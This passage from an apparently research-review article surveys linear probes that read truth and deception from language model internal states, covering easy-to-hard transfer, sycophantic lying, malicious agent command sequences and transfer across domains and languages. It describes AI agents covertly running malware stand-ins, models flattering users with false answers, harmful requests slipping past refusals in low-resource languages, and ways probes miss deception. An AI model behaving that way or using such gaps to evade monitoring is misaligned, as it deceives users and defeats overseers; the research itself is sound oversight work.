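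The toy labels taught the probe to use familiarity, but number comparisons have no political content, so their labels cannot have taught it to use political leaning. They didn't teach it to ignore politics either. Unless the probe's direction is orthogonal to the direction for political leaning, a strongly partisan statement will shift the probe's score, and tests on number comparisons would not reveal this. A source set can therefore fail because another property correlates with truth in it, or because that property never varies in it.

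### Training sets with few bad examples

An overseer looking for rare misconduct will have mostly examples of good behaviour. This should be a serious problem for probes that subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state. Suppose the first number in a state records the word at the end and the second records truth. For a correct claim, the "Yes" state is (5, 1) and the "No" state is (−5, −1). If every claim in the training set is correct, these are also the averages, so subtracting them leaves (0, 0) everywhere and removes truth along with the word. In a balanced set, the averages would be (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and subtracting them would remove only the word.

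On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did get worse when every training solution was correct. When every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, although the subtraction should have hurt them just as much. Canavan and his colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

The more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. In the safe ones, an AI agent honestly carried out a task, and in the malicious ones, it also tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe, which scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The share of safe sequences could not affect this probe because it never trained on them.

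This is the study's strongest evidence for reusing a probe, since comparing numbers has very little in common with spotting malware. On the 8-billion-parameter model, though, the same method scored only 0.67. CCS reached 0.75 on that model with a balanced training set, so the smaller model's states contained useful information that the easy-to-hard probe missed.

Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, which suggests that something other than truth was the most salient feature. In Llama-2-70B, they separated along the same direction. If the same holds for the newer models, number comparisons would teach a probe more about truth in the larger one. But the larger model may simply be better at recognising malicious commands. The data is also flawed, because 58% of the safe sequences contain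 at least one command written by a weaker model and none of the malicious ones do. A probe could gain some of its AUROC by detecting the weaker model's style.

The label-free methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced training sets. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences are about equally long, so a probe that detects length can't use it to tell them apart.

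### Questions without a factual answer

To see whether the methods give middling scores to claims with no definite answer, Canavan and his colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They compared the methods' confidence on the two kinds of claim with

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all)

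where Var is the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, and "all" is an equal mixture of the two. If half the maths scores are 1, half are −1 and every political score is 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the political scores are spread in the same way as the maths scores, it is 50%.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but relative confidence was below 60% for every method that lacked labels from the mixed set, including the easy-to-hard probe. These methods were about as confident about values as about maths, and sometimes more so. A supervised probe did much better when the researchers gave it a target of 0.5 for value judgements, so the model's internal states did differ between the two kinds of claim.

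The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics, scoring one kind of claim high and the other low. The theorems about its loss allow this, because the division is confident and consistent even though it has nothing to do with truth. The mixture is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and a less obvious difference between the two halves might have affected CCS less. Bootstrapped prompting marked the politically liberal answers as correct. It still separated correct from incorrect maths solutions well, so its accuracy on questions with correct answers did not reveal its confidence on questions without them.

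### Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard cases

The two approaches might correct each other's weaknesses, because unlabelled hard cases reveal which features are salient there, and easy labels can help to rule out the wrong ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this in two ways. One was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard cases and the ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. The other was to take 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or those found by PCA, and let the easy labels decide how much each one counts:

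weight ∝ e^((AUROC on easy cases − 0.5) / 0.1)

A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons gets about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of one at chance. Another version without labels combines the directions by vote, reversing any that disagree with the majority so far.

These combinations sometimes helped. Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning on the fact-checking data, but they still picked up the rival feature in the online comments. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The researchers also tried grouping similar contrast pairs before subtracting the averages, a technique others had designed to remove salient distractions, but it made no appreciable difference when the prompt included the professor's answer.

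The gains may be limited because a direction gets more weight for sorting number comparisons well. In the toy example, a direction that tracks only familiarity, (0, 1), and one that tracks only truth, (1, 0), both have an AUROC of 1 on the easy cases, so they would get equal weight.

Canavan and his colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, more demanding consistency conditions, or models that deliberately interfere with the probe. They suggest using the model's rough first guesses to select a more balanced training set, but they did not try this.

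### Reuse itself or narrow examples

Failures like these could mean that probes trained on easy cases don't work on hard ones, or just that number comparisons are a poor choice of easy case. Moving from easy to hard cannot be the whole problem, because the professor's answer and political leaning also misled most of the label-free methods, which trained on the hard cases themselves.

The best evidence that narrow examples are to blame comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who trained a new probe on elementary facts and included questions where the facts conflicted with the instructions. On the instruction test with Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe had an AUROC of 1.000, while an earlier probe trained on similar facts without those conflicts had 0.105. The new probe also did better on answers by the fact-denying characters (0.976 against 0.885), which is stronger evidence because its training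 included no such characters. The added questions were as easy to label as the rest.

More data without such exceptions does not help. In the same comparison, the probe fitted to the largest training set, which had 129,776 responses, scored 0.032 on the instruction test. Canavan and colleagues added more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets to the number comparisons and got similar results in preliminary tests on the maths problems with added salient features. Those datasets add topics such as cities and companies, but no professors with wrong answers. In the toy example, this is like adding more statements at (1, 3) and (−1, −3).

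So the failures are mainly evidence against narrow training sets, where "narrow" means lacking exceptions, not just lacking variety. But fixing such a set requires knowing which exceptions to include. On Google's Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for rival properties almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 on the answers of the fact-denying characters. Something else must have misled it, and the researchers expect there are more rival properties they have not identified.

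An overseer can rule out some alternatives to truth by finding easy cases where they differ from it, such as the many easy truths that sound odd, or a simple sum that a professor gets wrong. The hardest alternative to rule out this way is the overseer's own opinion, which is what a human simulator reports, because that opinion agrees with the truth on every case she can label correctly.

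## Whether truth has one internal direction or several

Better source cases help only if what a probe learns from them also applies to other cases. That depends on the second premise of the argument for reuse, that a model represents truth in the same form on source and target cases. Researchers have tested this premise mainly by training probes in one domain (a subject or type of statement) and testing them in another, and have reached opposite conclusions.

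### Simple facts as source cases

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes the best case for a shared direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues fitted four kinds of probe to short statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They then applied the probes to Llama-3.1-8B's internal states for exam questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU, each followed by a right or a wrong answer. The probes did better than chance, and usually improved when the prompt included solved examples. Making three of the five examples wrong had little effect, which suggests that the probes were responding to the final answer and not the whole prompt.

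For comparison, Bao and his colleagues fitted probes to about 4,000 question–answer pairs from MMLU and tested them on the rest. These probes generally had a lower AUROC than the ones fitted on simple facts. That is surprising, because a probe fitted on the target domain usually serves as the upper bound on performance.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) points out a problem with gold labels that may explain this. The labels record what is true, which can differ from what the model has learned. An 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know the answers to many exam questions, so the labels on those questions are little better than noise for finding the model's own representation of truth. It knows nearly all the simple facts. If this explanation is right, easy cases are better for finding that representation, even for someone who could label the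 hard ones.

Other evidence also supports a single direction. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe only on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52, and at layer 25 of the same model it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. To check that their probes weren't creating the direction themselves, Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random ones. AUROCs on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

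A probe that transfers may still not be very useful. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, 55% of its answers were right. A probe fitted on simple facts classified a fifth of the answers as false, and 64% of the rest were right. These figures imply that the probe caught about 35% of the wrong answers and misclassified 7% of the right ones. Bao and his colleagues also warn that their probes may track widely held beliefs, which coincide with the truth on simple facts.

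### Seven tasks with little in common

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that a model has many largely unrelated directions for truth. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A model answered each question, a second model marked the answer, and a probe was trained to predict the mark from the first model's internal state at the end of its answer. Probes transferred well among three sets that test recall of facts, but in most other pairings, a probe trained on one set did much worse on the target set than a probe trained on the target set itself.

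Azizian and his colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The probes for two of the recall sets had a similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. They also fitted probes that set most of their weights to zero, to see which of the 3,584 numbers in a state each probe needed. Most pairs of probes had less than 15% of these numbers in common.

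A similarity of, say, 0.3 is too high to call "orthogonal", because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, in absolute value. The argument also rests on how well probes transfer between sets. When the researchers trained a probe on six of the sets and tested it on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially. They also tried combining the six separate directions, using labels from the seventh set to choose the best weight for each. This combination did worse than a probe fitted directly on the seventh set, so that probe used some information that the other six directions didn't capture.

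### Why the same model can support both views

Both teams included Llama-3.1-8B among their models, so the choice of model can't fully explain their different conclusions. One difference is that Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, whereas Azizian and colleagues compare each score with that of a probe fitted on the target task. A score of 0.65 could therefore count as successful transfer by the first standard and poor transfer by the second.

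The teams also labelled different things. In the MMLU test, the researchers supplied the wrong answers, and the model might well have recognised them as wrong. Azizian and his colleagues labelled only answers the model had written. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so. Its internal state may represent the answer as true, but the answer would be labelled wrong. A probe can then match the labels only by detecting something else, such as signs of doubt, and a model's doubt about a sum may differ from its doubt about a name. Such probes could therefore fail to transfer even if truth had a single direction.

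The choice of layer also matters. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while one that works with or without "not" accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the second accounted for more than the first. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for this model, and their probes transferred from plain to negated statements on only four of the six topics. They attribute such failures to smaller models' limited ability, since a 70-billion-parameter chat model succeeded on all six, but part of the cause may be that they read the smaller model at too early a layer. Azizian and colleagues mostly used the last layer, where internal states may reflect the model's upcoming output more than the truth, though they got similar results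 three quarters of the way through the model.

### How the source dataset changes the result

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept the method the same and changed only the source. They wrote statements about city locations, medicine uses and word meanings, as well as about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. The table gives its average score over 16 models, where 1 means every statement is classified correctly and 0 is no better than guessing.

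| Source of the probe | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe fitted on cities had the highest score on its own subject but the lowest average, 0.63, on the two subjects it was not fitted on. The probes fitted on medicines and word meanings averaged 0.76 and 0.81. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the difference to the wider range of subjects in the statements about word meanings. A very high score on held-out source cases can therefore be a sign that the source is too narrow, and someone who chose among these probes by that score would choose the one that transferred worst. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because for each pairing of source and target they come from the layer that did best on the target.

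Transfer between two datasets also depends on which one the probe is trained on. A probe trained on medicines scored 0.82 on cities, but one trained on cities scored only 0.62 on medicines. The angle between the two probes is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also question whether truth has a single direction even within one domain. They fitted separate probes for "true" and "false". The two probes' directions were not exact opposites, which they would be if falsehood were just the absence of truth. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, even with a procedure that allowed them to abstain.

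### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are right, because a model can have general and specific truth directions at once. They built datasets for seven domains.

| Domain | Counts as honest | Counts as false or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
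| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | a correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | an incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | the model keeps its earlier answer | the model drops its earlier answer for the user's |
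| Expectation-inverted lying | a false statement, after a request to play a dishonest person | a true statement, after the same request |

To produce sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU without any context. They then asked again, adding a short biography that described the user as, for example, a physics professor at Stanford, and stating which answer the user preferred. Llama-3.3-70B switched from its own answer to the user's in 8.5% of cases. Each lie has a matching honest case with the same question and biography, but in which the user prefers the answer the model first gave. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

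Probes tested on the same domain they were fitted on had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes fitted on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. But the probes fitted on truth scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and a probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. When Ying and his colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain.

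The expectation-inverted lying dataset labels a true statement as the lie, because the user asked for dishonesty. A perfect detector of factual correctness would score 0 on this dataset, and a perfect detector of broken expectations would score 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they detected neither well. A probe trained on these reversed labels should rank ordinary facts partly backwards, which would explain the score of 0.28.

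For the same reason, the probe trained on everything can't be detecting factual correctness. To do well, it has to rank true statements above false ones in five domains and below them in another. It may be tracking compliance, which von Klinski and colleagues found in many earlier probes. In four of the five truth datasets, the user asks for a fact, so only a true statement complies. When the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, the false statement complies. Von Klinski and colleagues label such cases the other way, by what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and an overseer who wants to know the facts should do the same.

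### Absent or just not found

Ying and colleagues infer from the joint probe that a model may have a shared truth direction even when a probe trained on one domain fails on another. Training on one domain may miss the shared direction, as in the familiarity example, where the probe came out as (2, 6) although the truth direction was (1, 0) in every case. Earlier researchers had concluded from such failures that the model represents truth differently in the two domains.

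*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from tests on other question sets. Each set had its own readable signal, but transfer required training on more than one set together. This combined training raised the scores of three chat models by 23 to 42 percentage points, while GPT-2, a much older model, gained at most about 5.

The inference is sound, but the success of a joint probe doesn't prove that the model has a common representation of truth either. Suppose a state has three numbers. Sums use only the first, which is 1 for true and −1 for false, and history uses only the second in the same way. A probe fitted on sums has the direction (2, 0, 0) and gives every historical claim a score of 0. Fitted on equal numbers of both, the difference in means is

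(0.5, 0.5, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

This direction classifies every case in both domains correctly, although the two representations have nothing in common. It is the sum of two directions, one specific to each domain. If the third number represents truth in biology, the joint probe gives every biological claim a score of 0.

A result from Azizian and colleagues fits this picture. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than the separate probes, and about as well as one made by adding the separate probes' weights. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping directions would interfere with each other. However, directions that overlap positively would reinforce each other, so the result doesn't settle whether the directions are nearly orthogonal. Their joint probes did badly on domains left out of training, which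 is a better test.

### Measuring the angle that matters

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in the space of internal states as equally important, although states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. In Ying and colleagues' data, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores.

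Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each dimension by how much the target states vary along it. For two directions a and b,

similarity = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target states, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, aᵀΣb just means multiplying the matching entries of a and b, multiplying each product by that number's variance, and adding up the results.

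Take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the weighted similarity is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

Almost all the variation comes from the first number, which both probes treat the same way, so they give nearly the same scores. The weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target cases.

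Ying and colleagues compared probes from each domain with probes fitted on the target domain. A straight-line fit on weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in the transferred probes' AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This weakens the evidence from ordinary cosines in earlier work, but not the evidence from failed transfer.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let s be the difference between a probe's average scores for true and false target cases, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, then

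AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

similarity ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. At s = 0 the AUROC is 0.5 and the similarity 0. At s = 1 they are 0.76 and 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both level off in much the same way as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. It held with an R² of at least 0.93 across three models and 24 datasets, some of which had nothing to do with truth. The relationship is looser when the reference probe uses the difference in means (0.79) or when one class is much larger than the other.

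The measure therefore explains transfer, but an overseer can't use it to predict that transfer will fail. It compares the source probe with one fitted on the target domain, which requires target labels, and anyone who has those labels can test the source probe directly. The follow-up paper suggests finding the reference direction without labels, for example by contrast-consistent search. The measure would then show only how well the source probe agrees with whatever direction the search finds. In experiments by Farquhar and his colleagues, the search sometimes found a direction that tracked the presence of the word "Banana" instead of truth.

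### Erasing directions

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues erased some of them and examined what remained. Erasing a direction means subtracting each state's component along it. For example, erasing (1, 0) turns the state (3, 1) into (0, 1), so a linear probe can no longer use the first number.

The researchers fitted a probe on all the domains, erased its direction, fitted another on what was left, and so on. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on a benchmark in which a model lies about insider trading. Later directions also worked well in every domain, so there is more than one general direction. The researchers then erased these, along with others shared by smaller groups of domains, and fitted new probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the rest.

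In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to predict truth in one domain, then refitted probes on the others. Each new probe remained almost perfect in its own domain. It fell to chance on the erased domain, as expected, but also failed on some but not all of the remaining domains. This could happen if different groups of domains share different directions, for instance if definitional and empirical truth share one direction with fictional truth and another with logical truth. When the researchers fitted a simple model of this sharing to their results, it assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains.

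This is good evidence that transfer is a matter of degree, but weaker evidence that each domain has its own kind of truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and his colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. A direction that works only on the fictional statements could reflect a pattern in how that model writes false statements about fiction.

### What post-training changed

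Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several models, using probes fitted on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements. On sycophantic lying, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The direction for sycophancy was also less similar to the directions for the other kinds of truth in the chat models.

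Ying and his colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not alter the geometry and check whether flattery increased. The effect was also less robust in Qwen models, where it appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. Further training can move one kind of dishonesty away from the source cases while leaving the source cases as easy to classify as before, so an oversight probe that worked on an earlier version of a model needs testing again.

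### Why the general direction steered poorly

If the general direction were the model's own measure of truth, moving its states along that direction should affect its answers. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

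before and after adding a multiple of a direction at layer 15. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case, and about 7% less likely in the second.

These effects were small. They were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and almost absent where it favoured the wrong one, so steering slightly raised or lowered the model's confidence in answers it already had right. The useful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

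Ying and his colleagues offer two explanations. The test may have disadvantaged the general direction, because it contained only factual questions and the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, like (1, 1, 0) in the example with sums and history, with only the specific ones affecting the model's output. Such a sum would still work for monitoring in the domains it came from, because a probe only has to read the model's states.

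*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to read deception from a model's representations doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found the reverse: the direction from an earlier truth probe influenced their models' answers almost as strongly as their own did, but it transferred poorly between subjects. So measuring a direction's effect on the output can't replace testing whether it transfers.

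### What a shared direction is worth without target labels

If finding a shared direction requires labels from the target domain, it is of little direct use to someone without those labels, but its existence still affects what she should try next. Without a shared direction, she would have to get some labels in the new domain or give up on linear probes there. If there is one and training on a narrow source fails to find it, a better mixture of sources might work, as training on word meanings instead of cities suggests.

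Researchers can also limit the directions a probe may use before training it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) records a model's states while it plays harmless and harmful characters, and keeps only the few directions along which these characters differ most. Probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better between datasets when restricted to those directions than when given the full states. This restriction needs no labels from the target, but it assumes that dishonesty in the target resembles the characters' dishonesty.

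A more cautious response is to accept fewer answers. Azizian and colleagues raised the thresholds of probes trained on six tasks, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. With the ordinary threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and far more on some tasks. The strictest method reduced this to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

Differences in subject are easier to deal with than differences in difficulty. An overseer who can't answer the hard questions in a subject can usually still find easy ones, so she could include every subject she knows about in the source cases, as Ying and his colleagues did. They recommend training on data as varied as possible, and warn that a new kind of deception may still escape detection. But their datasets do not show whether a direction shared by easy cases across many subjects also holds for the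 hard cases. Even within one subject, the probe that Poulis and colleagues fitted on lists of two cities failed on lists of five.

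## Reading and realigning internal states across languages

Going from two cities to five makes a statement less familiar but also adds steps to checking it, so if a probe then fails, either change could be the reason. Translation comes closer to changing only familiarity. "Colorado shares a border with Wyoming" is true in English, Polish and Turkish, so labels for English claims also apply to their translations, even if the translations look nothing like the probe's source cases.

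Some questions translate poorly. For *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025), professional translators translated TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for, and the translators had to add "in English" for it to make sense. Another asks about the benefits of eating an apple a day. Its correct answer is the same in Basque, but someone who has never heard the proverb is less likely to believe the wrong one. Questions about American law are specific to one country in every language, and their answers can change over time. Questions about plain geographical facts avoid most of these problems.

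### Three ways to fail in another language

A probe fitted on English statements can fail on Swahili ones for three reasons. The model may not represent the property in Swahili, or it may represent it along a different direction. The direction may also be the same but with all the scores shifted up or down, so that only the threshold is wrong.

The simple probe with direction (4, 0) and threshold 0 shows how the threshold can fail while the direction still works. In English, the false statements have the states (−1, 1) and (−3, 1), which score −4 and −12, so the probe classifies them as false. Suppose translation adds 5 to the first number of every state. The false states become (4, 1) and (2, 1), which score 16 and 8, so the probe classifies both as true. The true states move from (3, 1) and (1, 1) to (8, 1) and (6, 1), which score 32 and 24. Every true statement still scores higher than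 every false one, so the AUROC is 1, but the probe classifies only half the statements correctly. A threshold of 20 would classify all four correctly.

If an overseer knew that half the translated statements were true, she could find this threshold without labels by averaging their scores, which gives 20. But if nine in ten were false, the average would be 0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.6, and with that threshold the false statement that scores 16 would still pass as true.

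As with hard questions, refitting the probe on labelled Swahili statements helps to show whether the property is missing from the model's representations or only lies along a different direction. If an English probe ranks the Swahili statements well but misclassifies many of them, it only needs a new threshold.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept about the same AUROC after further training rotated the model's harmfulness direction by up to 35°. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

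Sometimes a poor result in one language comes from a software fault. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.501, about chance level, for one large model on claims in Chinese. The tokenizer had dropped every Chinese character, so all the prompts were empty. With a working tokenizer, the AUROC was 0.855.

### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Chat models that refuse harmful requests in English often answer the same requests in low-resource languages, which have little text online. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Khmer and Yoruba.

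Aziz and his colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages, using the difference in means. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85, but harmful requests scored lower there. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to set a better threshold. This looks like the third failure. Adding the direction to the model's states restored many of the missing refusals.

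Balani and Panda (2026) object in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the harmless requests in that test were too easy to recognise. They fitted probes in English and applied them to nine other languages. When the harmless requests had nothing in common with the harmful ones, the lowest AUROC on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.977, for Amharic. They then used harmless requests worded like harmful ones. French still scored 0.993, but Telugu fell to 0.791, Swahili to 0.786 and Amharic to 0.561.

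Balani and Panda conclude that the model represents harmfulness more weakly in low-resource languages. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never fitted a probe in the target languages, and the scores could have been just as low if the direction had changed instead. Poor translation could also have lowered the scores, since a small translation model produced the requests and a single word may separate a harmful request from its harmless lookalike. Their best evidence against this is that the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were of about the same quality, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. But the model also needs about eight tokens in Telugu for what English expresses in one word. When Balani and Panda also controlled for this, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant. With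 only nine languages, they could not separate the effect of resource level from that of token count.

### Detectors of false answers

Several teams have trained detectors of false answers in one language and tested them in another. In most of these studies the model generates the answers itself, so their content can differ between languages. For example, a model may give the right capital for a country in English and the wrong one in Bengali, and the detector has to flag the wrong answer.

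Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, about capitals, countries, official languages and academic subjects. The questions were in English, German, Hindi and Bengali, and all but the academic ones were also in Urdu. The models did much worse outside English. On capitals, their average accuracy was 77% in English and about two thirds lower in Bengali and Urdu.

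The detectors are small neural networks that use either the states of the model's last layer or its attention scores, which describe how much the model draws on each earlier token. When Datta and colleagues trained and tested attention-based detectors in the same non-English language, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 on capitals. Those trained only in English scored 0.80 in English, but 22% lower in German (about 0.62) and 30–35% lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu (about 0.52 to 0.56, little better than guessing). Training one detector on all five languages brought the scores back to between 0.67 and 0.72.

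So the models' internals contain information about false answers in all these languages. But pooled training needs labelled answers in every target language, so its success doesn't count as transfer between languages. The pooled detector may just combine several language-specific signals, as a joint probe can combine one direction for sums and another for history.

The signal itself may differ less between languages than the failed transfer suggests. The last layer prepares the next word, so information taken from it probably depends more on the language than information from the middle layers. The detectors also aren't linear, so even a uniform shift of the states can change the ranking and lower the AUROC.

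In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) corrected for such shifts. They tested six models on 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic. Their detector uses summaries of the model's internal activity, such as how much the states change from layer to layer and how probable each word of the answer was. They rescaled these features separately in each language so that the distributions matched, which requires no labels. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test language.

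| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector from the other language worked about as well as one from the same language. For SILMA, detectors from the other language did worse than guessing in both directions. SILMA and ALLaM are the two models whose developers focused on Arabic, and Alansari and her colleagues suggest that their representations of the two languages are less well aligned. This could not be predicted from the English scores. The English detectors for SILMA and Qwen2.5 had almost the same AUROC in English,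 but in Arabic SILMA's scored 0.433 and Qwen2.5's scored 0.667. The test sets had fewer than 200 questions, and GPT-4o decided which answers were false, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports higher scores with a more elaborate detector, which combines statistics from up to 32 layers. On one benchmark, its AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the paper pools the English data with the translations, and it is not clear that the detector was trained on English alone. The answers were also supplied with the questions, not generated by the model under test. In the second benchmark, the correct answers were reference answers and a small language model wrote the false ones, so a detector could partly rely on differences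 in style.

Many people mix languages within a sentence, as in Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, made synthetic Hinglish by replacing about 40% of the content words in Hindi texts and questions with English ones. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about the texts. Linear probes trained on ordinary Hindi or English detected the false answers in Hinglish with AUROCs from 0.876 to 0.991. Hindi probes did better than English ones in all six comparisons, probably because the Hinglish sentences kept their Hindi grammar and most of their Hindi words.

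These scores may be too high. Only 17 of Mistral's answers to the 2,242 Hindi questions counted as correct, although each question came with a text containing the answer. Singh counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched the reference answer. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often answer in English when asked in another language. An English answer to a Hindi question would count as wrong by Singh's measure even if it were right. A probe could then score well by detecting the language of the answer.

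### The same claims in eight languages

Ahmad and colleagues avoided this problem by giving eight chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, finished claims to judge as TRUE or FALSE. They used 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Nearly three quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. A claim's score is how strongly the model favours TRUE over FALSE as its next word.

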